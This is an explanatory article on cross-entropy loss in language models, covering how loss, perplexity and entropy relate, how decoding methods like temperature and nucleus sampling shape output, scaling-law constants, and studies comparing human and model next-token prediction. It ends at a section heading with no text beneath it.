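# Cross-entropy loss and the quality of generated text: why a language model's writing can be more predictable than its training data and also better

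## What the loss measures, and what it leaves out

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by adjusting a neural network until it gives high probability to the words that people actually wrote next in an enormous collection of human text. This training reduces a number called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. A low loss means that the model predicts human text well, but it doesn't measure the quality of the model's own writing. That writing can be both more predictable than the text the model learned from and better. This seems paradoxical mostly because it is easy to confuse quantities that have similar names and nearly identical formulas.

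### Scoring a text

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, based on thousands of tokens of earlier text.

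Predictions of single tokens are enough to yield a probability for a whole text, by the chain rule of probability:

P(w1, w2, …, wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × … × P(wn | w1, …, wn−1)

The upright bar means "given". Long products of numbers below one soon become tiny, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token is the surprise of that token to that model. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of zero, and a token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (Base-2 logarithms give bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

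The sentence "i want english food" shows the arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) score it in an earlier chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* with one of the simplest language models, which predicts each word from only the word before it. The model's probabilities come from counts in 9,332 sentences that people put to a dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. Taking logarithms of these probabilities gives the last column.

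| Token | Probability given the token before | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| i (opening the sentence) | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| english | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The surprises add up to 10.39 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.000031 for the whole sentence. About two thirds of the total comes from the word "english". Dividing the total by the five tokens gives an average surprise of 2.08 nats per token, which is the model's loss on this sentence.

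Replacing "english" with "chinese" lowers the loss to 1.71 nats and makes the sentence about six times as probable, but no better written. The model gives it a higher probability because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often than English food.

Training a large model uses the same calculation on a vast scale. At each position, the training program feeds the network the true preceding tokens, takes the probability the network gives to the true next token, and computes minus its logarithm. The probabilities of the other tokens affect this value only because all the probabilities must add up to one. The program averages these values over a batch of text and adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average. It always uses the author's real tokens as context, even where the network would have chosen others. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing.

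Researchers often report the loss as a perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The English-food sentence has a perplexity of 8.0, meaning that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely options. More context lowers perplexity. On a test set of 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that uses no preceding words, 170 for one that uses one, and 109 for one that uses two. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens.

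The lowest average loss a predictor can achieve is the entropy of the text, which is the average surprise to a predictor that knows the true probabilities. For example, suppose a language has three words, red, green and blue, drawn at random with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A predictor that knows these probabilities still has an average loss of 0.64 nats (a perplexity of 1.89), and no predictor can do better on average because the words are drawn at random. A predictor that treats the three words as equally likely has an average loss of 1.10 nats. The extra 0.46 nats, called the excess loss, comes from its own error. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human language, so its entropy is also unknown, and a model's loss gives only an upper bound on it.

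### How a model writes

To generate text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. The rule for picking tokens greatly affects the resulting text.

Plain sampling draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. At the other extreme, greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, which makes the output the same every time and, Jurafsky and Martin note, often generic and repetitive. Temperature covers the ground between them. The program raises every probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they again add up to one. At temperature 1 nothing changes; below 1 the likely tokens gain at the expense of the unlikely, and as the temperature approaches zero the procedure turns into greedy decoding. With the four tokens that might follow "So long and thanks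 for", the textbook's figures are these:

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 2, it keeps only "all" and "the", with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 after rescaling. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, that set is "all", "the" and "your". The advantage over top-k is that the set shrinks when one token is much more likely than the others and grows when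 hundreds of words would fit.

The argument for discarding any tokens during sampling rests on the least likely ones. The last step of the network, a function called the softmax, cannot output a probability of exactly zero, so, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains, even absurd continuations receive some probability. Each is rare, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they come up often enough to spoil a passage. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal (2023) proved that discarding every token below a probability threshold can guarantee that all the remaining tokens have a nonzero probability in the true distribution, though any threshold also discards some legitimate tokens.

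All of this applies to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The chatbots people use have also gone through post-training. Developers first train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, still with the cross-entropy loss but on a much narrower kind of text. They then take pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, and use reinforcement learning or a similar method to make the preferred kind more likely. They can also reward answers that pass a program's check. From the preference stage on, the model is no longer being trained to predict what an author wrote next.

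### Four quantities

With these terms in place, it is possible to separate four things that discussions of "how good the model is" tend to mix:

- (a) The surprise of human text to the model. On average, per token, this is the loss.
- (b) The surprise of the model's own text to itself. The model writes, and the same model then scores what it wrote.
- (c) How well a person guesses the next word of human text.
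- (d) The quality of a text by some standard outside the model, such as readers' ratings, correct answers or games won.

The first two are easy to confuse because they have the same formula. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) write both as an average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the text. The average in (a) is over text that people wrote, and the average in (b) is over text that the model wrote. A model is entropy calibrated when the two averages are equal.

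Base models at temperature 1 generally fail this test because they have higher perplexity on their own text than on human text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, reported that GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human web text and 61.2 on its own long outputs. The cause seems to be teacher forcing. In training the model always continues human text, but when it writes it continues its own, and one strange token can lead to a context unlike any in the training text. Braverman and colleagues also proved that even when the excess loss is small, the gap between (a) and (b) can, in the worst case, grow with the square root of the text's length. Cao and colleagues tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters and found that large and small models drifted at about the same rate on Wikipedia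 passages and stories, though the larger ones did better on computer code.

Changing the picking rule can reverse the order. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of the same model, continue 5,000 openings of web documents. The human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Plain sampling produced text with a perplexity of 22.73, but a temperature of 0.9 lowered that to 10.25, top-k sampling with k = 40 to 6.88, and greedy decoding to 1.50. The model's text went from less predictable than human text to far more predictable, but its ability to predict human text didn't change, because every run used the same weights.

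One can also treat the low-temperature version as a new model and score everything with its adjusted probabilities, which is how Cao and colleagues proceed. On this accounting (b) falls and (a) rises. The four-token example shows why. Suppose people really do continue "So long and thanks for" with the probabilities in the temperature 1 column. Then (a) and (b) are both 1.21 nats. At temperature 0.5, the surprise of the adjusted model's own choices drops to 0.93 nats, but the surprise of the human choices goes up to 1.32, because people still write "your" and "that" as often as before and the adjusted model now gives those words less probability. Cao and colleagues found the same exchange in real models, both when they lowered the temperature and when they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. So a chatbot can be worse than its own base model at predicting human text,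 and its users may well prefer it. (They also proved that lowering (b) without raising (a) is possible in principle, by a procedure that they themselves call impractical.)

Human guessing, (c), is how well people predict text. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* describes how researchers since Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, have measured this by having people guess or bet on the next letter. An essayist may do this badly and still write well, so comparing a model's loss with a person's guessing score doesn't show whose writing a reader would prefer.

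Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, directly lowers only (a). The model never continues its own text during this stage, so (b) does not enter the calculation. Nobody grades a finished passage, so (d) does not either, and (c) is a fact about people. Training does change (b) and (d) as by-products, and the effect can be large. Jurafsky and Martin observe that lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on practical tasks, but they add that it does not guarantee it and advise testing on the task itself.

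For a given model and way of sampling, (b) can be lower than (a) while (d) is higher for the model's text than for the human text, even though the model learned everything from the human text. A small example shows how. Jurafsky and Martin give "Their are two midterms" as an example of an error, where "There are" is the more probable phrase. Suppose a model learns from writers who make this mistake one time in a hundred, and it learns that rate perfectly. Each mistake then has a surprise of 4.6 nats, which counts towards (a). A program that always picks the model's likelier word writes "There" every time, at a surprise of 0.01 nats. Its text is more predictable than the writers' text and has better spelling.

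Predictability alone doesn't make text good. A program that prints "the the the" with probability 1 at every step produces text with zero entropy. Predictability helps in the spelling example, "There are", because the most likely word is also the correct one. Whether the same is true for a story or a proof depends on what makes human text hard to predict.

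## What the loss is made of: model error, good alternatives and writers' mistakes

Better training can remove a model's excess loss but not the entropy of the text. That entropy comes both from writers having several good ways to say something and from their mistakes.

### The model's own error

Fix one position in a text and everything that comes before it. Let p(w) be the true probability that a writer continues with the word w, and q(w) the probability that the model gives to w. (Whole words stand in for tokens here.) The surprise of w to the model is −log q(w), and w comes up with probability p(w), so the expected loss at this position is

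loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where Σ means adding up over all the words. Adding and subtracting log p(w) inside the sum turns this into

loss = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

The sum on the left is the entropy, which depends only on the writers. The sum on the right is the excess loss, or KL divergence, which depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

The excess loss is never negative. The logarithm of a number x is at most x − 1, so Σ p(w) log [q(w) / p(w)] is at most Σ q(w) − Σ p(w), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The excess loss is Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)], which has the fraction inverted and therefore the opposite sign, so it is at least zero. It is zero only when the model gives every word its true probability. The same holds for whole texts, because their excess loss is an average over positions.

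Suppose that at some position writers choose the best word 60% of the time and each of four worse words 10% of the time. An exact predictor gives the words these probabilities, so its surprise is 0.511 nats when the writer picks the best word and 2.303 nats when the writer picks another. Its loss is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 1.228 nats, all of which is entropy. The table compares this predictor with three others for the same writers.

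| Predictor | Probability of the best word | Probability of each worse word | Loss on the writers' text (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.228 | 0 |
| Exact, at temperature 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 1.539 | 0.311 |
| Equal chances for all five words | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.382 |
| Nearly certain of the best word | 0.99 | 0.0025 | 2.403 | 1.175 |

The nearly certain model is the worst predictor of the four, worse even than the one that treats all five words alike. This is because 40% of the time the writer picks a word to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 400, which gives a surprise of 5.99 nats. But if each model writes by plain sampling, the nearly certain model produces the best word 99% of the time and the exact predictor only 60%. A developer who chose between these two by loss alone would pick the exact predictor, which makes a mistake in four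 choices out of ten.

In the temperature row, squaring and rescaling the probabilities raises the best word's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, so mistakes drop from 40% to 10% of choices. The loss on the writers' text rises by 0.311 nats, all of it excess loss, because no sampling setting changes how the writers wrote.

Suppose a flawless text has the best word at every such position. The exact predictor's loss on it is 0.511 nats per position, which is 0.717 nats less than its loss on text by the writers it learned from. The perplexity is 1.7 for the flawless text and 3.4 for the writers' text.

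Flawless text can be this predictable and still rarely occur. Over 20 such positions, if the choices are independent, the flawless passage is more probable than any other single passage, but only about one writer in 27,000 produces it. Writers make eight mistakes on average. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, make the same point with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 flips is all heads, but it occurs only 0.08% of the time. More than 53% of trials give 13, 14 or 15 heads, because many different sequences have that many. Plain sampling from an exact model therefore produces text with the usual number of mistakes, even though the model assigns the highest probability to the version without any.

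### Good alternatives and mistakes

All of the 1.228 nats in this example come from mistakes. If the writers always chose the best word, their text would have no entropy at this position and the exact predictor would have no loss. At most real positions, though, several words would do equally well, and a writer who picks one of them at random adds to the entropy without making a mistake.

To separate the two, sort the words into good ones (the best choices) and bad ones (all the rest). Each word belongs to one group only, so its probability is the probability of its group times the probability of the word within the group. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the writers' choices gives

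H(word) = H(good or bad) + P(good) × H(word, given good) + P(bad) × H(word, given bad)

Here H stands for entropy. H(good or bad) is the uncertainty about whether the writer will make a mistake at this point. H(word, given good) is the uncertainty about which good word the writer will use if they get it right, and H(word, given bad) is the uncertainty about which mistake they will make if they get it wrong. In the example, H(good or bad) is 0.673 nats, the good words contribute nothing because there is only one, and the bad words contribute 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.555 nats. The total is the same 1.228 nats.

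If writers instead split the 60% evenly between two equally good words, using each 30% of the time, the entropy rises by 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.416 nats, to 1.643. They still make a mistake 40% of the time, so the increase comes entirely from having a second good way to write the sentence. A higher loss on one text than on another is therefore not evidence that the first text has more mistakes, even when the model's predictions are exact.

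Good alternatives also narrow the gap in surprise between flawless text and the writers' text. A flawless writer who uses the two good words equally often gives the exact predictor a surprise of 1.204 nats, only 0.439 less than the average for all writers. With six equally good words, each has a probability of 10%, the same as each mistake, and the gap is zero. With twelve, each at 5%, flawless text has a surprise of 3.00 nats against 2.72 for the writers' text, so flawless text is harder to predict. Flawless text is more predictable only if the good words tend to be individually likelier than the mistakes, which is easier when there are fewer of them. That is plausible for spelling and arithmetic, where there is often one right answer and many wrong ones, but much less plausible for the first line of a story.

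Splitting the entropy in this way requires a standard of quality, and the loss doesn't supply one. Some editors accept only "different from", while others also allow "different to" and "different than". The probabilities of the three phrases in a collection of text are the same whichever editor is right, and so is the loss of any model on that collection. In the example with five words, three standards divide the same 1.228 nats in completely different ways (the last row is 0.001 short because of rounding):

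| Standard of quality | Good or bad | Among the good words | Among the bad words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 60% word is a best choice | 0.673 | 0 | 0.555 |
| All five words are equally good | 0 | 1.228 | 0 |
| Only one of the 10% words is a best choice | 0.325 | 0 | 0.902 |

If all five words are equally good, the writers make no mistakes and all the entropy is legitimate variety. The last row describes something like a popular misconception, where most people write the wrong thing and only one in ten gets it right. Training on prediction leads to the same probabilities in all three cases. Measuring how much of a model's loss comes from writers' mistakes therefore requires a separate judge, such as an answer key or a panel of editors, and the result will depend on which judge is used.

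The entropy also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor is given. Suppose that 60% of writers always choose the best word, and the other 40% always choose one of the four worse words at random. At the start of a text, nothing distinguishes the careful writers from the careless ones, and the exact predictor's loss is 1.228 nats. After a few pages, the text shows which kind of writer produced it, and the loss is zero on the careful writers and 1.386 nats on the careless ones, an average of 0.555. The average falls because the predictor is no longer uncertain whether the next word will be the best one or a worse one, even though the writers choose words exactly as before.

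*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a general form of this distinction. It divides the lowest achievable loss into a "resolvable" part, which extra context reduces, and a "subjective" part, which no context reduces. This division differs from the one between mistakes and good alternatives. In the example, the extra context removes some of the surprise that mistakes cause, and the remaining 0.555 nats also come entirely from mistakes.

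### The constant in scaling laws

Researchers have tried to infer the unknown entropy of real text from the way the loss falls as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. Such formulas are called scaling laws. The term with N is the loss added by the network's limited size, even if it is trained perfectly, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training. As N and D grow, both terms shrink towards zero and the constant E remains. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E from the fit as 1.69 nats per token and wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of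 natural text". *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) still describes E in this way.

The figure of 1.69 is the level at which a fitted curve flattens out. The losses in the original plot run from 5 down to about 2, all above 1.69, so the figure depends on how the curve continues beyond the data.

The estimate of E has already changed once. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off the published figure, refitted the same formula and got E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up.

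The refit changes the estimate of how much error a model has left. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With these numbers, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 is excess loss. The refitted formula predicts 1.97 nats, of which 0.16 is excess loss. The correction therefore cut the estimate of Chinchilla's error by almost a third.

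Even a correct fitting procedure leaves the five constants uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for other values of the constants that matched the observed losses at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the resulting curves to much larger models, the estimates of how much computation a given loss would take differed by factors of between 14 and 146. E is one of the five constants, and it is hard to estimate because, over the range that anyone has observed, a curve that falls slowly to a low floor can look very much like one that falls quickly to a higher floor.

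The estimated limit of the loss also depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative, the Farseer law, on computer programs. The Chinchilla formula gives a substantial limit, and the Farseer law gives one close to zero. The paper argues for a limit near zero on the grounds that in any finite collection, a long enough stretch of text occurs only once, so only one token ever follows it. This is true, but it makes the collection predictable only to someone who has effectively memorised it, and does not make a new program any easier to predict.

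Even if the constant were exactly right, it would be the entropy of one mixture of text, split into tokens in one way, for a predictor that sees a limited amount of preceding text. The 1.69 estimate comes from a mixture of 45% web pages, 30% books, 10% news, 10% C4 (another large collection of web pages), 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia, and the derivation of the formula assumes a maximum context length. The constant also differs for other text. In fits of the same formula, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a language model wrote.

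The constant also doesn't mark a human level of ability. These experiments included no human predictions or answers to compare with a model's. A model whose loss had reached the entropy would predict exactly how often writers of every kind make each choice in each context, which no person knows. Sampled at temperature 1, it would also make those writers' mistakes, as the exact predictor in the example does 40% of the time.

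### A split by rank

The usual explanation for why the loss falls more slowly in very large models is the constant, because less and less of the loss remains above that floor. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes another explanation, based on a different way of splitting up the loss. It starts from the rank of the author's token in the model's list of candidates. The rank-based error is the number of tokens to which the model gives a higher probability than the author's token, so it is 0 if the author's token ranks first and 4 if it ranks fifth.

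Let p_e be the share of positions in a test collection where the error is e, and let Q_e be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the author's token at those positions. Minus the logarithm of Q_e is then the average surprise at that rank, so the loss is −Σ p_e log Q_e. The values of Q_e need not add up to one. Writing C for their sum and q_e for Q_e / C gives

loss = −Σ p_e log p_e + Σ p_e log (p_e / q_e) − log C

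Yan and colleagues call the three parts error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence. Error-entropy, −Σ p_e log p_e, is low when the author's token nearly always has the same rank; in a trained model, that is the top rank. Self-alignment, Σ p_e log (p_e / q_e), measures the mismatch between how often the author's token has each rank and how much probability the model typically gives it there. Confidence, log C, is higher when the model gives high probabilities to the authors' tokens, and the formula subtracts it.

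Error-entropy is attractive because it depends on how the model ranks tokens, and temperature changes their probabilities without changing their ranks. In the five-word example, suppose the four worse words differ very slightly in probability, so that each has its own rank. The exact predictor then has an error-entropy of 1.228 nats, and its self-alignment and confidence are both zero. At temperature 0.5, error-entropy is still 1.228 and self-alignment is 0.311, which add up to the loss of 1.539. At this single position, error-entropy equals the entropy and self-alignment equals the excess loss. These equalities don't hold in a real collection, which pools ranks from many contexts.

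But error-entropy can't separate mistakes from good alternatives any better than the loss can, because an "error" here is any word the author wrote other than the model's top candidate, whether a misspelling or a good synonym. If the 60% is split almost evenly between two equally good words, the exact predictor's error-entropy rises to 1.643 nats. Yan and colleagues argue that lowering error-entropy teaches a model to tell right from wrong, but this is true only where the author's word was the right one.

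The researchers computed the three parts for 32 models, the largest about a hundred thousand times the size of the smallest, on Wikipedia, C4 and computer code from GitHub. They checked how closely each part followed a power law, which is a straight line when both size and loss are on logarithmic scales. Across all the models, the line accounted for 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia, 90% on C4 and 72% on GitHub. For the loss itself, the figures were 84%, 87% and 67%. The other two parts, self-alignment and confidence, followed no consistent pattern. Error-entropy made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a lower share in large ones, which the researchers give as the reason the loss of large models departs from the straight line.

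These improvements are modest, and within single families of models the ordinary loss sometimes fits better, as it does for the Pythia models on C4. Yan and colleagues also fitted lines with no constant term, so their experiment compares error-entropy with a version of the scaling law that has no floor. Whether error-entropy would do better than a power law plus a constant remains untested.

### Models' estimates of the entropy of English

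A more direct way to estimate the entropy of English is to use a model's loss on unseen text as an upper bound, much as Shannon used people's guesses. Researchers usually convert the loss to bits per character to compare models that split text differently.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss changes as a model is given more of the preceding text. They ran four fairly small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages, Wikipedia, news, stories and poetry. On web pages the loss per character kept falling up to the longest context they could measure, about 10,000 characters, so text several pages back still helps to predict the next word. Beyond 1,000 characters, the losses of three of the four models were almost identical. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the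 same method, because counting how often long stretches of text recur is infeasible, and notes that the upper bound this gives on the text's entropy becomes exact only for a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data.

Part of the fall comes from words that become almost certain. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grows, the model predicts the next token with near certainty in a growing fraction of cases, while its uncertainty about the remaining tokens shrinks slowly. An average loss therefore describes few positions well, because many have almost no entropy and much of the total comes from a minority where the text could continue in several ways.

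Two later papers give numbers. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits a curve to losses at different context lengths and extends it to unlimited context. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates across publicly released models of different quality, each given 512 bytes of context (512 characters of ordinary English text). It also gives the measured losses of two large models from Chinese companies, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

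| Source of the figure | Text | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, extended to unlimited context | C4 web pages | 0.72 |
| OLMo, extended to unlimited context | Wikipedia | 0.69 |
| OLMo, extended to unlimited context | Poetry | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, measured | Test text with 512 bytes of context | 0.682 |
| Kimi-K2-Base, measured | Same | 0.638 |
| Released models, extrapolated | Same | 0.593 |

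The two Chinchilla constants come to between 0.5 and 0.65 bits per character if a token averages four to five characters, as it does for the models that Scheibner and colleagues used. Apart from those for poetry, the estimates are therefore fairly close, at roughly 0.5 to 0.75 bits per character. This agreement supports the order of magnitude but little more, because the texts, context lengths and models all differ. The OLMo figures also include whatever error a small model would still make with unlimited context.

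The extrapolated values have the same weakness as the constant in scaling laws. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* uses a curve with a non-zero limit built into it. Scheibner and colleagues saw no levelling off on web pages and think the entropy per character could fall to zero as the context grows. The measured part of the curve is consistent with both a non-zero limit and a limit of zero.

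Agreement between a model's loss and its own uncertainty does not prove that the model has reached the entropy. That uncertainty is the average surprise that would result if the model's probabilities were correct. Scheibner and colleagues found close agreement at long contexts in three of the four models they studied, but they warn that this could have other explanations. For instance, the two can also match when a model's probabilities are wrong. In the five-word example, the predictor that gives all five words equal chances has an uncertainty of 1.609 nats and a loss of exactly 1.609 nats, yet 0.382 nats of that loss is its own error.

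None of these estimates separates good alternatives from mistakes, and the figure for poetry shows how little one can conclude without that separation. OLMo's loss per character is about two thirds higher on poetry than on web pages. Scheibner and colleagues leave open how much of the difference between kinds of text comes from the text itself and how much from the models' training data. Some of it is presumably due to the many ways a good line of verse can continue. The loss doesn't rule out that poets also make more mistakes than people who write web pages, though hardly anyone would conclude that they do.

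## Why a better predictor can be a worse writer

A model that predicted perfectly would still copy the mistakes of the people who wrote its training data. Real models also add their own errors, which can ruin a text while adding almost nothing to the loss. People, by contrast, write coherent text without much trouble but are poor at guessing what somebody else will write next.

### People against models

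Claude Shannon used a guessing game in 1951 to measure how well people predict text. His subjects read part of a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guessed each next letter until they got it right. In principle, someone who would make the same guesses in the same order could reconstruct the text from the number of guesses each letter took. Shannon used how often his subjects needed one guess, two guesses and so on to estimate the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

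Counting guesses shows how a person ranks the candidates, but not how much likelier the person thinks the first is than the second. To find that out, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next character in 1978. Players divided all their capital among 27 characters (the letters and the space), and the right character paid 27 times the stake. A player who puts a share b of the capital on the right character therefore multiplies the capital by 27b. If the player starts with 1 and has S after n characters, then

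average surprise = log 27 − (log S) / n

where the player's stakes serve as the probabilities. Spreading the stakes evenly leaves the capital at 1 and gives a surprise of 4.75 bits per character. Cover and King arrived at about 1.3 bits. The two large Chinese models in the previous section needed 0.64 and 0.68 bits per byte, on different text and with a larger set of characters, so the comparison is only a rough one.

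Neither game used tokens, the units a language model predicts. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models at guessing the next token in web text. The 60 participants were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group. Each participant worked through a random piece of a web page, guessing the most likely next token and seeing the right answer before moving on to the following one. People were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every participant.

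A few hours of practice made little difference. Seven players each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses, and they scored between 26% and 32%. We can't tell from this how well a person could do after years of training, and we usually call a chess or Go program superhuman only if it beats people who have trained that long.

A single best guess also leaves out most of what the loss measures, because the loss depends on the probability given to the true token even when that token ranks fifth or fiftieth. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so a second game estimated them from comparisons. The player saw the start of a web page and two candidates for the next token, the true one and one from GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. The player then estimated the probability that a given candidate was the true one, choosing from eleven options ranging from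 1% to 99%.

Ratios like these are enough to recover a probability. Write h(y) for the probability that a person gives to the true token y. All the person's probabilities add up to one, so

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)]

where the sum runs over every token x, including y itself. Someone who thinks y twice as likely as one rival and four times as likely as another, and rules out everything else, gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.57. Asking about every rival would take about 50,000 questions per token. The researchers therefore sampled a few likely rivals from GPT-2 Small and weighted each answer to make up for the rivals they had left out. They also had to assume that all players share the same probabilities, since no single player answered enough questions about any one prompt.

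People also did worse than GPT-2 Small on this measure, but the result depends on 54 players, 1,640 comparisons and a scoring rule that some players found hard to understand. Under a simpler rule, a player who believed that GPT-2 imitates web text perfectly could not tell the two candidates apart and should answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing about which token the player found likelier. The researchers therefore designed the rewards so that the best strategy was to report how much likelier one token seemed than the other. A player who misunderstood this, or who was bad at estimating probabilities, would get a high perplexity without being bad at language. On the other hand, because each prompt had so few rival tokens, the method tends to underestimate the perplexity of any predictor that differs from GPT-2 Small, by up to half a bit per token in the researchers' tests.

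People are also at a disadvantage because they don't know where a tokenizer splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were complete words, 62% of the total, the accuracy gap between people and models shrank considerably. Part of that drop may be because the filter also removes many rare names, where a model's wide knowledge helps it most.

The researchers added that analysis during peer review and weakened their claims. They originally reported that people lost the perplexity game even to a two-layer toy model. In the published version, they compare people with GPT-2 Small and say that some people might beat it with enough practice. One of the researchers has since called the original results slightly overstated, but remains confident that people lose to the smallest base models anyone uses to generate text. The weaker claim is enough for the argument here, because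 GPT-2 writes much worse than a competent adult even though it is at least close to one at prediction.

### One good continuation, or odds on all of them

Writing requires only one acceptable continuation, but prediction requires the right probability for every possible continuation, including those the predictor would never choose and those that depend on facts the predictor may lack. For example, a novelist who needs a seven-digit phone number for a character can write down any number. If the novelist chooses at random, a reader has a one in ten million chance of predicting the number, which corresponds to a loss of 16.1 nats, and greater skill can't improve those odds.

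A writer can also choose the subject. Someone who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born can still write a good article about his films. But a predictor given the words "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" has a high loss on the next word unless it gives "Tupelo" a high probability. This example comes from *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, in which Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that language models have become too good at prediction to serve as models of human readers. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, they estimate, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also retain rare facts and phrases after a few exposures, and can look back at every earlier word of a long text.

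Psychologists can use reading times to compare a model's predictions with people's, because people slow down at words they didn't expect. Up to about 2022, models with a lower loss also matched people's reading times better. More recent studies with larger models have found the reverse. Oh and Linzen cite evidence that models predict proper names much better than readers do, and that this gap is widest for the largest models. They call the evidence that memory is the cause preliminary and correlational. Still, that explanation fits the Redwood games, where much of the models' advantage could come from information about web pages that no reader has or needs.

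Such knowledge lowers the loss in proportion to the surprise it removes, which may have little to do with how much a reader cares. For example, a model might learn from short stories whether a magazine writes dates as "12 May" or "May 12". If it used to give each form a probability of one half, learning the magazine's rule saves 0.69 nats at every date. The model might also learn that characters who have died don't go on talking. If it used to give a 5% probability to a dead character speaking at points where a human author would never allow it, learning better saves only −log 0.95, or 0.05 nats, at each such point. If both situations come up equally often, the date rule lowers the loss more than thirteen times as much. Yet a reader of the model's own stories would hardly notice the date format, but would certainly notice if a dead character spoke at one in twenty of these points.

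Shlegeris and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. A model has to devote capacity to every feature that helps predict the next token, including features that don't affect whether people find a text coherent. One model may therefore have a lower loss than another just because it has learned more about dates.

### Whole texts and single tokens

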